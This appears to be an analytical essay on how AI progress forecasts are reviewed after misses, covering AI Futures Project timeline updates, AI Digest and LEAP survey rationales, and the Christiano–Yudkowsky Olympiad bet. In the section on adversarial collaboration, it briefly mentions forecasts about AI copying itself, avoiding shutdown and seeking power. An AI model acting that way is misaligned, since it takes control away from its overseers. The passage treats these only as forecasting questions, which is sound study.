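The August update moved the forecasts only slightly earlier, but it changed the method. The AI Futures Project now also extrapolated from revenue and from *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo assumed that uplift would be 2 in August 2026, that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus 1 would double every 5 months. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May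 2028.

Kokotajlo's 5-month doubling time was another judgment call that assumed slower progress than the measured trend. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually capable model. Kokotajlo chose a longer one partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. With 3.5 months, the forecast date would have been about November 2027. Cotra had also lowered the measured rate of algorithmic progress, again for plausible reasons.

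All three methods in the August update gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three methods and all three used the same assumptions about the growth of computing power. They tried to avoid steering the result by choosing most of the inputs before looking at the answers, although Lifland had seen a simplified version first.

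### The November surprise

In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In February, a closely related measure had been further behind the scenario than any other.

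The August model had not predicted this. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. All the authors now expect that a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones, will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

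This is a miss by a model with published probabilities, which is rare in AI forecasting. But the outcome is uncertain, because METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure is near 1.3, AI's share of the acceleration is well under 1.7, and the August model may not have been far wrong.

The authors responded partly by filtering: they ran their existing model many times, kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and looked at when the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in those. The median was February 2027. It moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because that implies slower growth than most of the matching runs had. Filtering is the right response if the model is sound and something unlikely happened, but if the model has the wrong structure, the few remaining runs may match the November figure for the wrong reasons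 and be a poor guide to 2027.

Lifland and colleagues also used simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They then looked for the cause of the miss in the model's parameters and structure, but called the analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusion.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but considered it overdue. AI companies had been describing the acceleration for months, and Mowshowitz thought the authors shouldn't have needed METR to confirm it. Mowshowitz also put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

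### Did repeated review make the forecasts better?

The reviews clearly improved the model. They found the faulty graph, and the authors also realized that their model had ignored the time it takes to retrain AI systems with new algorithms. In August the authors discovered that they hadn't agreed on what they were forecasting. Some had allowed for government action that might slow AI down, while others had assumed there would be none. They now all forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically possible.

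It is much harder to say whether the dates got more accurate, because none of the milestones has arrived. The forecasts of late 2025 look worse than those from the previous spring if the November forecast is right, but that forecast could be an overreaction.

Lifland's experience shows how a reasonable lesson can mislead. In 2025, Lifland suspected that the project's first model contained unknown errors, and gave a median of 2030 for a milestone similar to the Automated Coder, when the model's forecast was December 2028. By August 2026, Lifland thought the later date had been better, and again chose a later date than the model's, though by a smaller margin. Three months later, the model's forecast of progress turned out to have been too slow. Unknown errors can make a forecast too early or too late, and one past case was weak evidence about the direction of the next error.

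If forecasters use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict which way they will move next, so a change of direction isn't a sign of failure. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates three times in 2026, which is too few changes to show a pattern. Mowshowitz's criticism amounts to saying that the last move was predictable, and it would gain support if their next few updates also moved the dates earlier.

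Greater confidence would not show that the reviews had worked, either. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty about when coding would be automated. The group replied that it should on average, but that they might become less certain if progress was slower than expected, because the remaining possibilities would be spread over more years.

The best available test uses quantities that resolve within months, such as revenue, time horizons and coding uplift. The project keeps dated versions of its forecasts online, so someone could give the December 2025 model the data available in August 2026 and compare its predictions for November with those of the August model. Because both models would use the same data, any difference in accuracy would come from the authors' changes. The comparison should also include a plain extrapolation of that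 data. One round would prove little, but the authors plan to publish updates regularly, and several years of rounds would be enough to tell whether their changes improve accuracy.

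## What recorded reasons explain about misses in AI surveys

Kokotajlo and Lifland could search their own model for the cause of a miss. Survey organizers usually have hundreds of numerical answers, a few dozen short explanations and no model to rerun. The explanations can still help account for a miss, because they sometimes include a belief that turned out to be false.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

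The AI Digest survey ran from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025, and 421 people answered some or all of its questions. Most found it through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts. Epoch AI reviewed the results and found that half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They were probably more optimistic about the pace of AI than almost anyone else.

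Five questions asked for the best score that any AI system would reach on a benchmark by the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
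| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly by coincidence. Midway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, twelve times the previous record. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) point out in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that this score was already higher than the median forecast made before the announcement. The median forecast made afterward turned out somewhat too high, and the two errors roughly canceled when the organizers combined everyone's answers.

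The RE-Bench result is also uncertain because it comes from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and another model might have scored higher. Some people predicted scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.8. Based on their rationales, Epoch AI suspects they hadn't considered the limit.

### Why forecasters missed on Cybench and SWE-bench

The largest benchmark miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. A few dozen people had explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two main problems with their reasoning. Some had stressed how hard the tasks were without extrapolating from existing scores, and it wasn't clear how they had chosen a number based on that difficulty. Many had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking contests might attract unwelcome scrutiny.

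That second belief is about what companies publish, so someone who held it could have been right about AI's hacking ability and still have forecast 62%. Without the rationales, a reviewer would probably have taken the whole miss as a sign that forecasters underrated AI.

The organizers had also given respondents an outdated starting figure. They said the best score was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median forecast was 27 points above the 35% figure, and the same gain from 45% would have given 72%. The outdated figure could therefore explain up to half of the miss, but only if respondents made their forecasts by adding an expected gain to it.

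Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified by about 7 points, and the reasons they gave don't explain the error. They had argued that the benchmark's tasks suited the new reasoning models, that companies worked hard to score well on it, and that scores tend to rise quickly once a benchmark is partly solved. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right. Faulty test questions are an unlikely explanation, since only about 5% to 10% of the questions seem to have errors and the models Epoch AI had run could together solve 87% of the problems. Epoch AI leaves open whether the overestimate was chance and advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much because of it.

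The overshoot may again be partly due to the starting figure. Some respondents reasoned from o3's reported 72%, which did not count under the resolution criteria because o3 had made five attempts at each problem and the question allowed only one. The best eligible score in December was 62%. Someone who started from 72% and forecast 88% expected a gain of 16 points, and the same gain from 62% would have given 78%, fairly close to the outcome. This is only a guess, since other respondents reasoned from 55%, but it would explain the overshoot without assuming that respondents misjudged how fast AI improves.

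The rationales were more informative about biological and other weapons. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high". Many argued that AI was unlikely to invent truly new threats, which seems to have been correct. But a model could also be rated "high" for giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. Respondents didn't expect that, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met this condition.

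Even here, the organizers could have decided there was no miss. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the question as ambiguous, but the final results list it as a yes.

Respondents overestimated public concern about AI. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and the result was about 0.6%. Some who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and safety fears to get people's attention. A reviewer would need to know whether they were wrong about the job losses or about how the public would react to them.

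Survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts, but those forecasts scored about the same as everyone else's. The survey therefore doesn't show whether people who expect human-level AI soon understand AI progress better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports similarly mixed results for the organization's staff, who did well on Cybench but expected too much progress on SWE-bench or RE-Bench.

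### Splitting the revenue miss

The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and Cotra's was $17 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of including the outcome. Only 64 of the 111 ranges included it, the lowest share for any question.

Of the 317 people who answered, 33 gave a rationale. Epoch AI read these to see whether people had misread the question the same way Cotra had. Nine respondents clearly meant annualized revenue and two clearly meant the yearly total. The other 22 wrote too vaguely to tell. Some of them said they would extrapolate previous trends without saying which trends.

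The review also found that the starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the total was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI does not divide the miss between the old starting figure and the growth that people expected, but its numbers are enough to do so. The median forecast implies that revenue would grow 3.4 times (16 ÷ 4.7), while it actually grew 4.75 times (30.4 ÷ 6.4). Taking logarithms turns the two errors into a sum:

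ln(30.4 ÷ 16) = ln(6.4 ÷ 4.7) + ln(4.75 ÷ 3.40)

0.64 = 0.31 + 0.33

By this calculation, the old figure explains 48% of the miss and slow expected growth explains 52%.

Epoch AI attributes more of the miss to growth. Many rationales assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. But tripling the original $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, which is below the median forecast, so the people who explained their forecasts may have expected slower growth than the typical respondent. If the growth factor was 3 rather than 3.4, the old figure explains 40% of the miss and growth explains 60%, so the two readings are fairly similar.

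Both readings assume that people multiplied a starting figure by a growth factor, but they may not have. The organizers also told respondents that OpenAI projected $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, so someone could have reached $16 billion by adding a few billion for the other two companies, without using the old starting figure at all. The rationales are too vague to rule this out.

The organizers weren't entirely to blame for the old figure either. They had said that OpenAI's number was from August, so a careful forecaster could have allowed for four more months of growth.

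### One panelist's two mistakes

A forecaster who reviews their own misses may remember more than they wrote in the rationale. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews forecasts he made on the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025. He forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

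Todd blames two mistakes for forecasts that were too slow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often chose a number about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that when scores grow by a steady factor, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives a forecast of 10% after three more years, while continuing to double it gives 32%.

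Only the error about scale was clearly a mistake at the time. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so a forecast between the two trends was reasonable. If progress had slowed again, the same forecast would have been too high, and Todd might now regret trusting the new trend so much.

The lesson about scale also has limits, because a score of 60% can't double. The SWE-bench forecasters knew that scores can climb steeply in the middle of a benchmark's range, but their forecasts were still too high.

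Todd writes that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterward. One of his 2026 forecasts gives this some support. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked what METR's longest time horizon at 80% reliability would be by the end of the year. Todd forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October he considered that forecast on track. The panel's medians were 3 to 3.5 hours, so he did much better than the panel.

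However, this is one forecast, and it covered about eight months, compared with sixteen for a forecast made in August 2025 about the end of 2026. Anyone who had just become more optimistic about AI would also have looked better during a year of fast progress. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue for the end of 2026 may turn out too high, as he acknowledges, although the outcome could still fall within his range. Showing that he had learned to judge trends better, and not just to raise his numbers, would require a few questions on which progress was slower than others expected.

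Cotra's experience shows the risk of learning too much from one year's errors. In her January 2026 review, she found that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in the AI Digest survey. A forecaster correcting for those errors would have lowered their benchmark forecasts for 2026, but Cotra's January forecast of time horizons soon looked too low.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports an August check of ten of its author's predictions about tasks such as playing video games, planning parties and solving math problems. It estimates that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Math was well ahead of schedule, while party planning and video were roughly on schedule. Even in a fast year, then, a general rule to expect more progress would have helped with some forecasts and not others.

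### LEAP forecasts overtaken within weeks

Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, LEAP asked for the best score that AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd, who had predicted 23% for 2026, gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025. By either figure, AI had reached the experts' median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

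This error looks huge partly because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment. Each one is worth almost 7 points, so the median expert expected AI to solve about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three different problems between them, though none had solved more than one. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem, it will solve at least five of 15 about 16% of the time. The question also counts the best score, so one lucky result is enough to raise it. Forecasters who thought about typical performance would have guessed too low even if they understood the technology.

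The METR question that Todd answered had a different problem. The best time horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP opened the survey on April 20, 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this was already close to the median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters, with more than seven months left in the year.

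Once again, the starting figure went out of date while people were answering. The median expert expected the horizon to become about 2.3 times as long by December. The same growth from 3.1 hours would give about 7 hours. If the experts' forecasts prove far too low, a reviewer in January will need to find out how many of them knew about Mythos.

LEAP has also repeated a question to see how people's views change. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists gave probabilities for how important AI will be in 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

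After seeing the same nine months of news, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much. The averages don't show this split, so they aren't enough to conclude that the superforecasters learned from underestimating AI, as they also had in the XPT. To find out what changed people's minds, the organizers would have to compare what each person wrote the first time with what they wrote the second.

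Rationales can also reveal disagreements that don't show up in the forecasts themselves. When LEAP asked about the value of AI companies and the growth of data centers, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some of them thought that a bubble was driving the growth, while others thought that AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring. If the forecasts come true, both sides will get good scores, even though one side's explanation will probably have been wrong.

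### A record of hits and misses

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a much longer record than either survey. Each edition contains about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Its authors grade these themselves in the following edition, but they publish a short justification for each grade and never edit the original predictions. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 graded predictions since 2018, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses.

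The predictions have no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether 33 hits out of 69 is good. That hit rate would be excellent calibration for someone who was 48% sure of each prediction and terrible for someone who was 90% sure. The authors say they deliberately choose unlikely events, but they don't say how unlikely they thought each one was.

The justifications mostly explain why a prediction received its grade. For example, one correct prediction was that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. According to the justification, the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on a web development ranking in July 2026, though it did not lead overall. The justification doesn't explain whether the prediction was based on cheaper training, better engineers or the large number of leaderboards.

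The authors' predictions about the AI industry from 2018 to 2024 scored 75%, with half credit for partly right ones, while those about investment and about geopolitics each scored 38%. This fits the authors' view that they understand technology companies better than dealmakers and governments. But investment and geopolitics had only four predictions each, so changing one miss to a hit would have raised either score to 63%.

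The authors also think they got the timing wrong more often than the direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were at the center of US export controls. They still count the early prediction as a miss, which is stricter than most of Tetlock's experts were with themselves. Timing doesn't explain some of their other misses, such as predicted mergers between chip companies that never happened.

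Two misses have their own postmortems, which identify more specific errors. The State of AI Report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fall because the robots had not found a market. It calls this its worst recent miss and says the authors underestimated how strongly a popular story can attract investors. The authors also expected Apple to lead a trend toward running AI on people's own devices. They now think they were right about the trend but wrong about the company.

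## Questions on which models of progress disagree

A survey with excellent rationales can still fail to show which model of progress is wrong, because rival models may imply similar probabilities for all of its questions. A *diagnostic question* is one for which rival models imply clearly different probabilities, and which resolves soon enough for people to use the answer.

Suppose a reader can't decide between a model that expects fast progress and one that expects slow progress, and gives each a 50% chance of being right. The likelihood ratio determines how much the reader should learn from each answer:

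| Fast model's probability of yes | Slow model's probability of yes | Belief in fast model after yes | Belief in fast model after no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

If both models give 90%, neither answer helps the reader choose between them, though a no would be surprising and might mean that the models share a mistaken assumption. In the second row, a no would be quite informative, but both models give it a low probability, so the reader will probably only move from 50% to 53%. Either answer to the third question moves the reader by 30 points.

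Questions like the third that also resolve soon are hard to find, because models that differ greatly in the long run can give similar predictions for the next few months. If AI's time horizons double every 12 months in one model and every 8 in another, the models predict growth by factors of 1.4 and 1.7 over half a year, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. Over three years the factors are 8 and 23, which are easy to tell apart, but by then the forecasters may be using other models.

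### Olympiad gold by 2025

In November 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to find a question on which their forecasts would differ. Christiano expected AI progress to be fairly gradual, with weaker systems changing the world noticeably before much stronger ones arrived. Yudkowsky thought it could be abrupt. They settled on whether, by 2025, an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

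Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025.

A gold medal would therefore favor Yudkowsky by a factor of at least 2, which Christiano called one "bit" of credit. Failure to win gold would favor Christiano by a factor of only 1.1 (92 ÷ 84). A reader who started undecided would be 67% sure that Yudkowsky had the better view after a gold, or 52% sure that Christiano did if there was none.

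In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced AI systems that had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. Three former medalists graded the OpenAI model's proofs and gave them 35 of 42 points, according to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

Yudkowsky won the bit, but it's less clear how much the result supports his model. He reached 16% by doubling the 8% that Metaculus forecasters gave at the time, not by deriving it from a theory of abrupt progress. Someone who believed in gradual but faster progress could also have given 16%. The experts and superforecasters in the XPT also gave gold a low probability, so underestimating AI mathematics was common among people with differing views.

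Christiano had written down beforehand how a gold would change his mind, which makes it possible to work out how well the question tested his own beliefs. He said that it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", meaning an abrupt one, from 30% to 50%. Together with his 8% for gold, the second figure implies:

P(gold, given hard takeoff) = 0.5 × 0.08 ÷ 0.3 = 13%

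P(gold, given no hard takeoff) = 0.5 × 0.08 ÷ 0.7 = 6%

Christiano thought an early gold was unlikely even if takeoff was going to be hard. If no AI had won gold, his 30% probability of a hard takeoff would have fallen only to about 28%. The question was a reasonable test of how soon AI would get good at mathematics, but a weak test of whether progress is gradual or abrupt.

The details of the result make it even weaker evidence. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. With a different set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold or shown a real advance. Christiano had also expected AI to fail on the hardest problem when he made his 4% forecast. OpenAI credited general-purpose training methods rather than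 ones built for the contest, but that fits both sides' views, since the success could have come from steady general improvement or from a new method that suddenly worked.

A more direct test would have been to ask whether AI would win a bronze or silver medal in the years before its first gold. That is likely if progress is gradual, but if progress is abrupt, AI could go straight to gold.

The two also hadn't fully agreed on the terms. Some of their early messages were about what AI could do by the end of 2025, but Christiano's 8% used a stricter definition, which required the AI to exist before that summer's contest. In a comment reproduced on a copy of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that a long delay between the contest and an announcement would make him more doubtful, because developers could adjust their system to the problems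 after seeing them. The July announcements came soon after the contest, but a result in November could have led to a dispute about the rules rather than about AI.

### Measuring what a question is worth

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to do systematically what Christiano did informally with his list of planned updates. Its AI Conditional Trees project uses AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities that is as informative as possible about AI risk, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues).

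A *conditional tree* starts with a distant outcome and a yes-or-no question that resolves much sooner. The forecaster estimates the probability that the answer is yes, then the probability of the distant outcome given each answer. Each answer is a branch, and the forecaster can add another question to any branch and repeat the process.

The value of a question is how much uncertainty its answer should remove on average. For an outcome with probability p, the standard measure of uncertainty is

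H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at 50%, where the forecaster is most uncertain, and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 100%. If q is the probability of a yes, the question's value is

H(now) − [q × H(after yes) + (1 − q) × H(after no)]

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of someone who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%. A question has a 20% chance of resolving yes. A yes would lower that forecast to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The formula gives the question a value of 0.811 − (0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878) = 0.042 bits. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.811 bits of uncertainty, so the question is worth about 5% as much as knowing the answer.

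By the same calculation, the Olympiad question was worth about 1% as much to Christiano as knowing for certain whether takeoff would be hard.

The measure has two weaknesses. It relies on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and they may respond differently when the time comes. It also depends on which distant outcome the organizer chooses. For example, a question can be very useful for finding out whether computing power or better algorithms drive AI progress even if it is almost no use for forecasting a catastrophe in 2100.

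### Looking for questions together

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together on research that could settle their dispute. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration on AI risk, 11 worried participants and 11 skeptics barely changed each other's minds, but they also looked for diagnostic questions. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, they proposed *cruxes*, questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would most change their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100.

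A question can be valuable to each side without bringing them closer. Suppose evaluators may find that AI has developed some dangerous ability. One hypothetical participant thinks there is a 50% chance that they will, and another thinks there is a 10% chance. The table shows their forecasts of catastrophe:

| | Worried participant | Skeptic | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 1% | 19 |
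| If evaluators find the ability | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 |
| If they don't | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 |

A yes would widen the gap. But the worried participant should expect an average gap of 17 points, and the skeptic should expect 11, because each thinks the answer will probably move the other person closer to their own view. If both gave the finding the same probability, the expected gap would equal today's gap, unless some answer would make the skeptic the more worried of the two. People who want to resolve a disagreement therefore need a question whose answer they already disagree about, and it isn't enough that both care about it.

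The best shared question the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. Worried participants would be reassured if years of progress went by without one.

Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of participants, learning the answer to this question would reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. Most of the other strong questions mattered mainly to one side. Worried participants' top questions tended to be about alignment research, while skeptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The usual subjects of AI surveys, such as AI's near-term economic effects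 and many measures of its capabilities, did not seem to be strong cruxes.

One reason is that the groups mostly disagreed about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the worried group and 90% for the skeptics. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. No question that resolves by 2030 can directly test predictions about the four centuries between those dates.

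The 5% figure is for one question, and several questions together might explain more. But their values can't simply be added, because the answers are probably related. Rosenberg and colleagues note that if METR finds power-seeking AI, it is also more likely that AI can write and deploy other AI on its own. They didn't ask how participants would respond to combinations of answers. A conditional tree could help, because the second question's value depends on the answer to the first.

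One of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would become more or less worried. This question is nearly useless for testing a model of progress because it doesn't specify what evidence would change the peers' minds. The answer may still be worth watching, since trusted peers might be responding to new evidence.

These results suggest that the argument about extinction is unlikely to be settled soon. Models of AI progress should be easier to test, because they imply different numbers for revenue, benchmark scores and time horizons within a year or two.

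### One question about two institutions

LEAP's Millennium Prize question seemed like a good test of what people believed about AI mathematics. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, panelists gave the probability that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving one of the problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was almost the same, 20.5%. Individual experts disagreed much more, with the middle half of their 2030 forecasts ranging from 10% to 50%.

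In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Many panelists who gave high probabilities relied on this remark. They also tended to think that modest improvements to existing language models would be enough, especially with proof-checking software and human collaborators.

Forecasters who gave low probabilities had two very different kinds of reasons. Some doubted AI's abilities, writing that the problems needed deep new concepts or that AI would first need an entirely new architecture. Others pointed to the Clay Institute's waiting period, which they thought made a yes resolution by 2027 or even 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became.

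A low forecast that the institute will recognize an AI-found proof by 2030 could come from doubt that AI will find a proof in time or doubt that the institute will recognize it by then. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 25% chance of finding a proof in time and the institute an 80% chance of recognizing it by 2030 if it does, while another gives 80% and 25%. Both forecast 20%. If AI then finds a proof, the first should raise the forecast to 80%, and the second only to 25%. The question separates their views only if someone also records the two probabilities behind each forecast.

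Dan Mayland's reasoning is unusually easy to follow because the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed him about it. He gave 2% for 2027 because, under the waiting rule, someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. His forecasts for later years were much higher and depended most on how seriously to take Hassabis. He also expected very powerful AI by 2040. He noted that past success was a poor guide, because people had worked on some of these problems for a century or more and had solved only one of the seven.

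His premortem was that he might have underestimated AI because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and vice versa, or that he might have believed too much hype. He thought underestimating AI was the more likely mistake, since AI systems were not going to get worse.

Events in the autumn of 2026 have already resolved the part about AI. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on September 8, about twenty months after Hassabis' remark, so Mayland was right to take the remark seriously even though a rival company found a solution first. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Claude, is written in the language of the proof checker Lean, and the Lean community independently verified it the day after its release, as MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* reports. This combination of a language model, a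 proof checker and a mathematician is close to what the more optimistic panelists had described.

Even so, the 2027 question may well resolve as no. Here is how three hypothetical forecasters would score:

| Forecast for 2027 | Reason | Brier score if no | Brier score if yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | AI may find a proof soon, but the institute will wait. | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| 2% | AI can't do this kind of mathematics. | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
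| 60% | AI will find a proof, and the institute will quickly say so. | 0.36 | 0.16 |

If the answer is no, the second forecaster gets a nearly perfect score despite being wrong about AI. The third does worst despite being right about AI, because they were wrong about the institute. The scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing a model of AI mathematics.

Mayland's 2% is also less safe than he thought, because it depends on a reading of the question that its text doesn't require. The criteria in LEAP's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, call for "credible reports by CMI that a solution has been found", where CMI is the Clay Mathematics Institute. They don't require the institute to award the prize, and they don't mention a waiting period. The two-year wait comes from the institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), which also require a solution to be published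 in a qualifying outlet and generally accepted by mathematicians before the institute will consider it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute could publicly say that someone has found a solution long before it considers awarding the prize, and it has already come close. In September 2026 it described the Navier–Stokes problem as "apparently" settled, according to MathWorld. On December 4, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of "enormous historic significance", but defended the institute's "unhurried" evaluation and said that rigorous human understanding of the proof was still to come. The institute lists both problems as "active" rather than solved.

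The Forecasting Research Institute will have to decide whether statements like these count. Under a generous reading, the question could resolve yes before the end of 2027, if a panel of mathematicians agreed that AI's contribution was substantial. The panel might not agree, since the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that mathematicians and AI models worked on the solution together. Under a strict reading, the question might not resolve yes even by 2030. The Clay Mathematics Institute took more than seven years to award its only Millennium Prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, and the same delay would push the Navier–Stokes prize to late 2033.

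Mayland is a superforecaster and a coauthor of the LEAP research, and he checked the fine print more carefully than most people would. But in his premortem he considered only ways he could be wrong about AI, not the possibility that the organizers would read the question differently.

### What LEAP asked about "rapid" progress

Respondents can also misread a question whose criteria are clear. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of its panelists would say, at the end of that year, that each one best matched what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which LEAP's first report misdescribed as a probability.

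The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, distinguishes three questions that the organizers had mixed up:

1. How likely is rapid progress?
2. How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
3. What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The survey asked the third question, but the main text of LEAP's report presented the answers as if they were about the first, and a footnote described the second.

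The answers can differ a lot even for someone who reasons perfectly. In one of titotal's examples, a person gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. That person should give the panel a 36% chance of choosing "rapid" (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2).

The best answer to the third question also depends on how the organizers score it. Suppose there is a 25% chance that 80% of panelists will choose "rapid" and a 75% chance that only 20% will. Under a squared-error score, the best answer is the average, 35%. Under an absolute-error score, it is 20%. Neither answer gives the 25% chance of the first outcome, which is what most readers would want to know.

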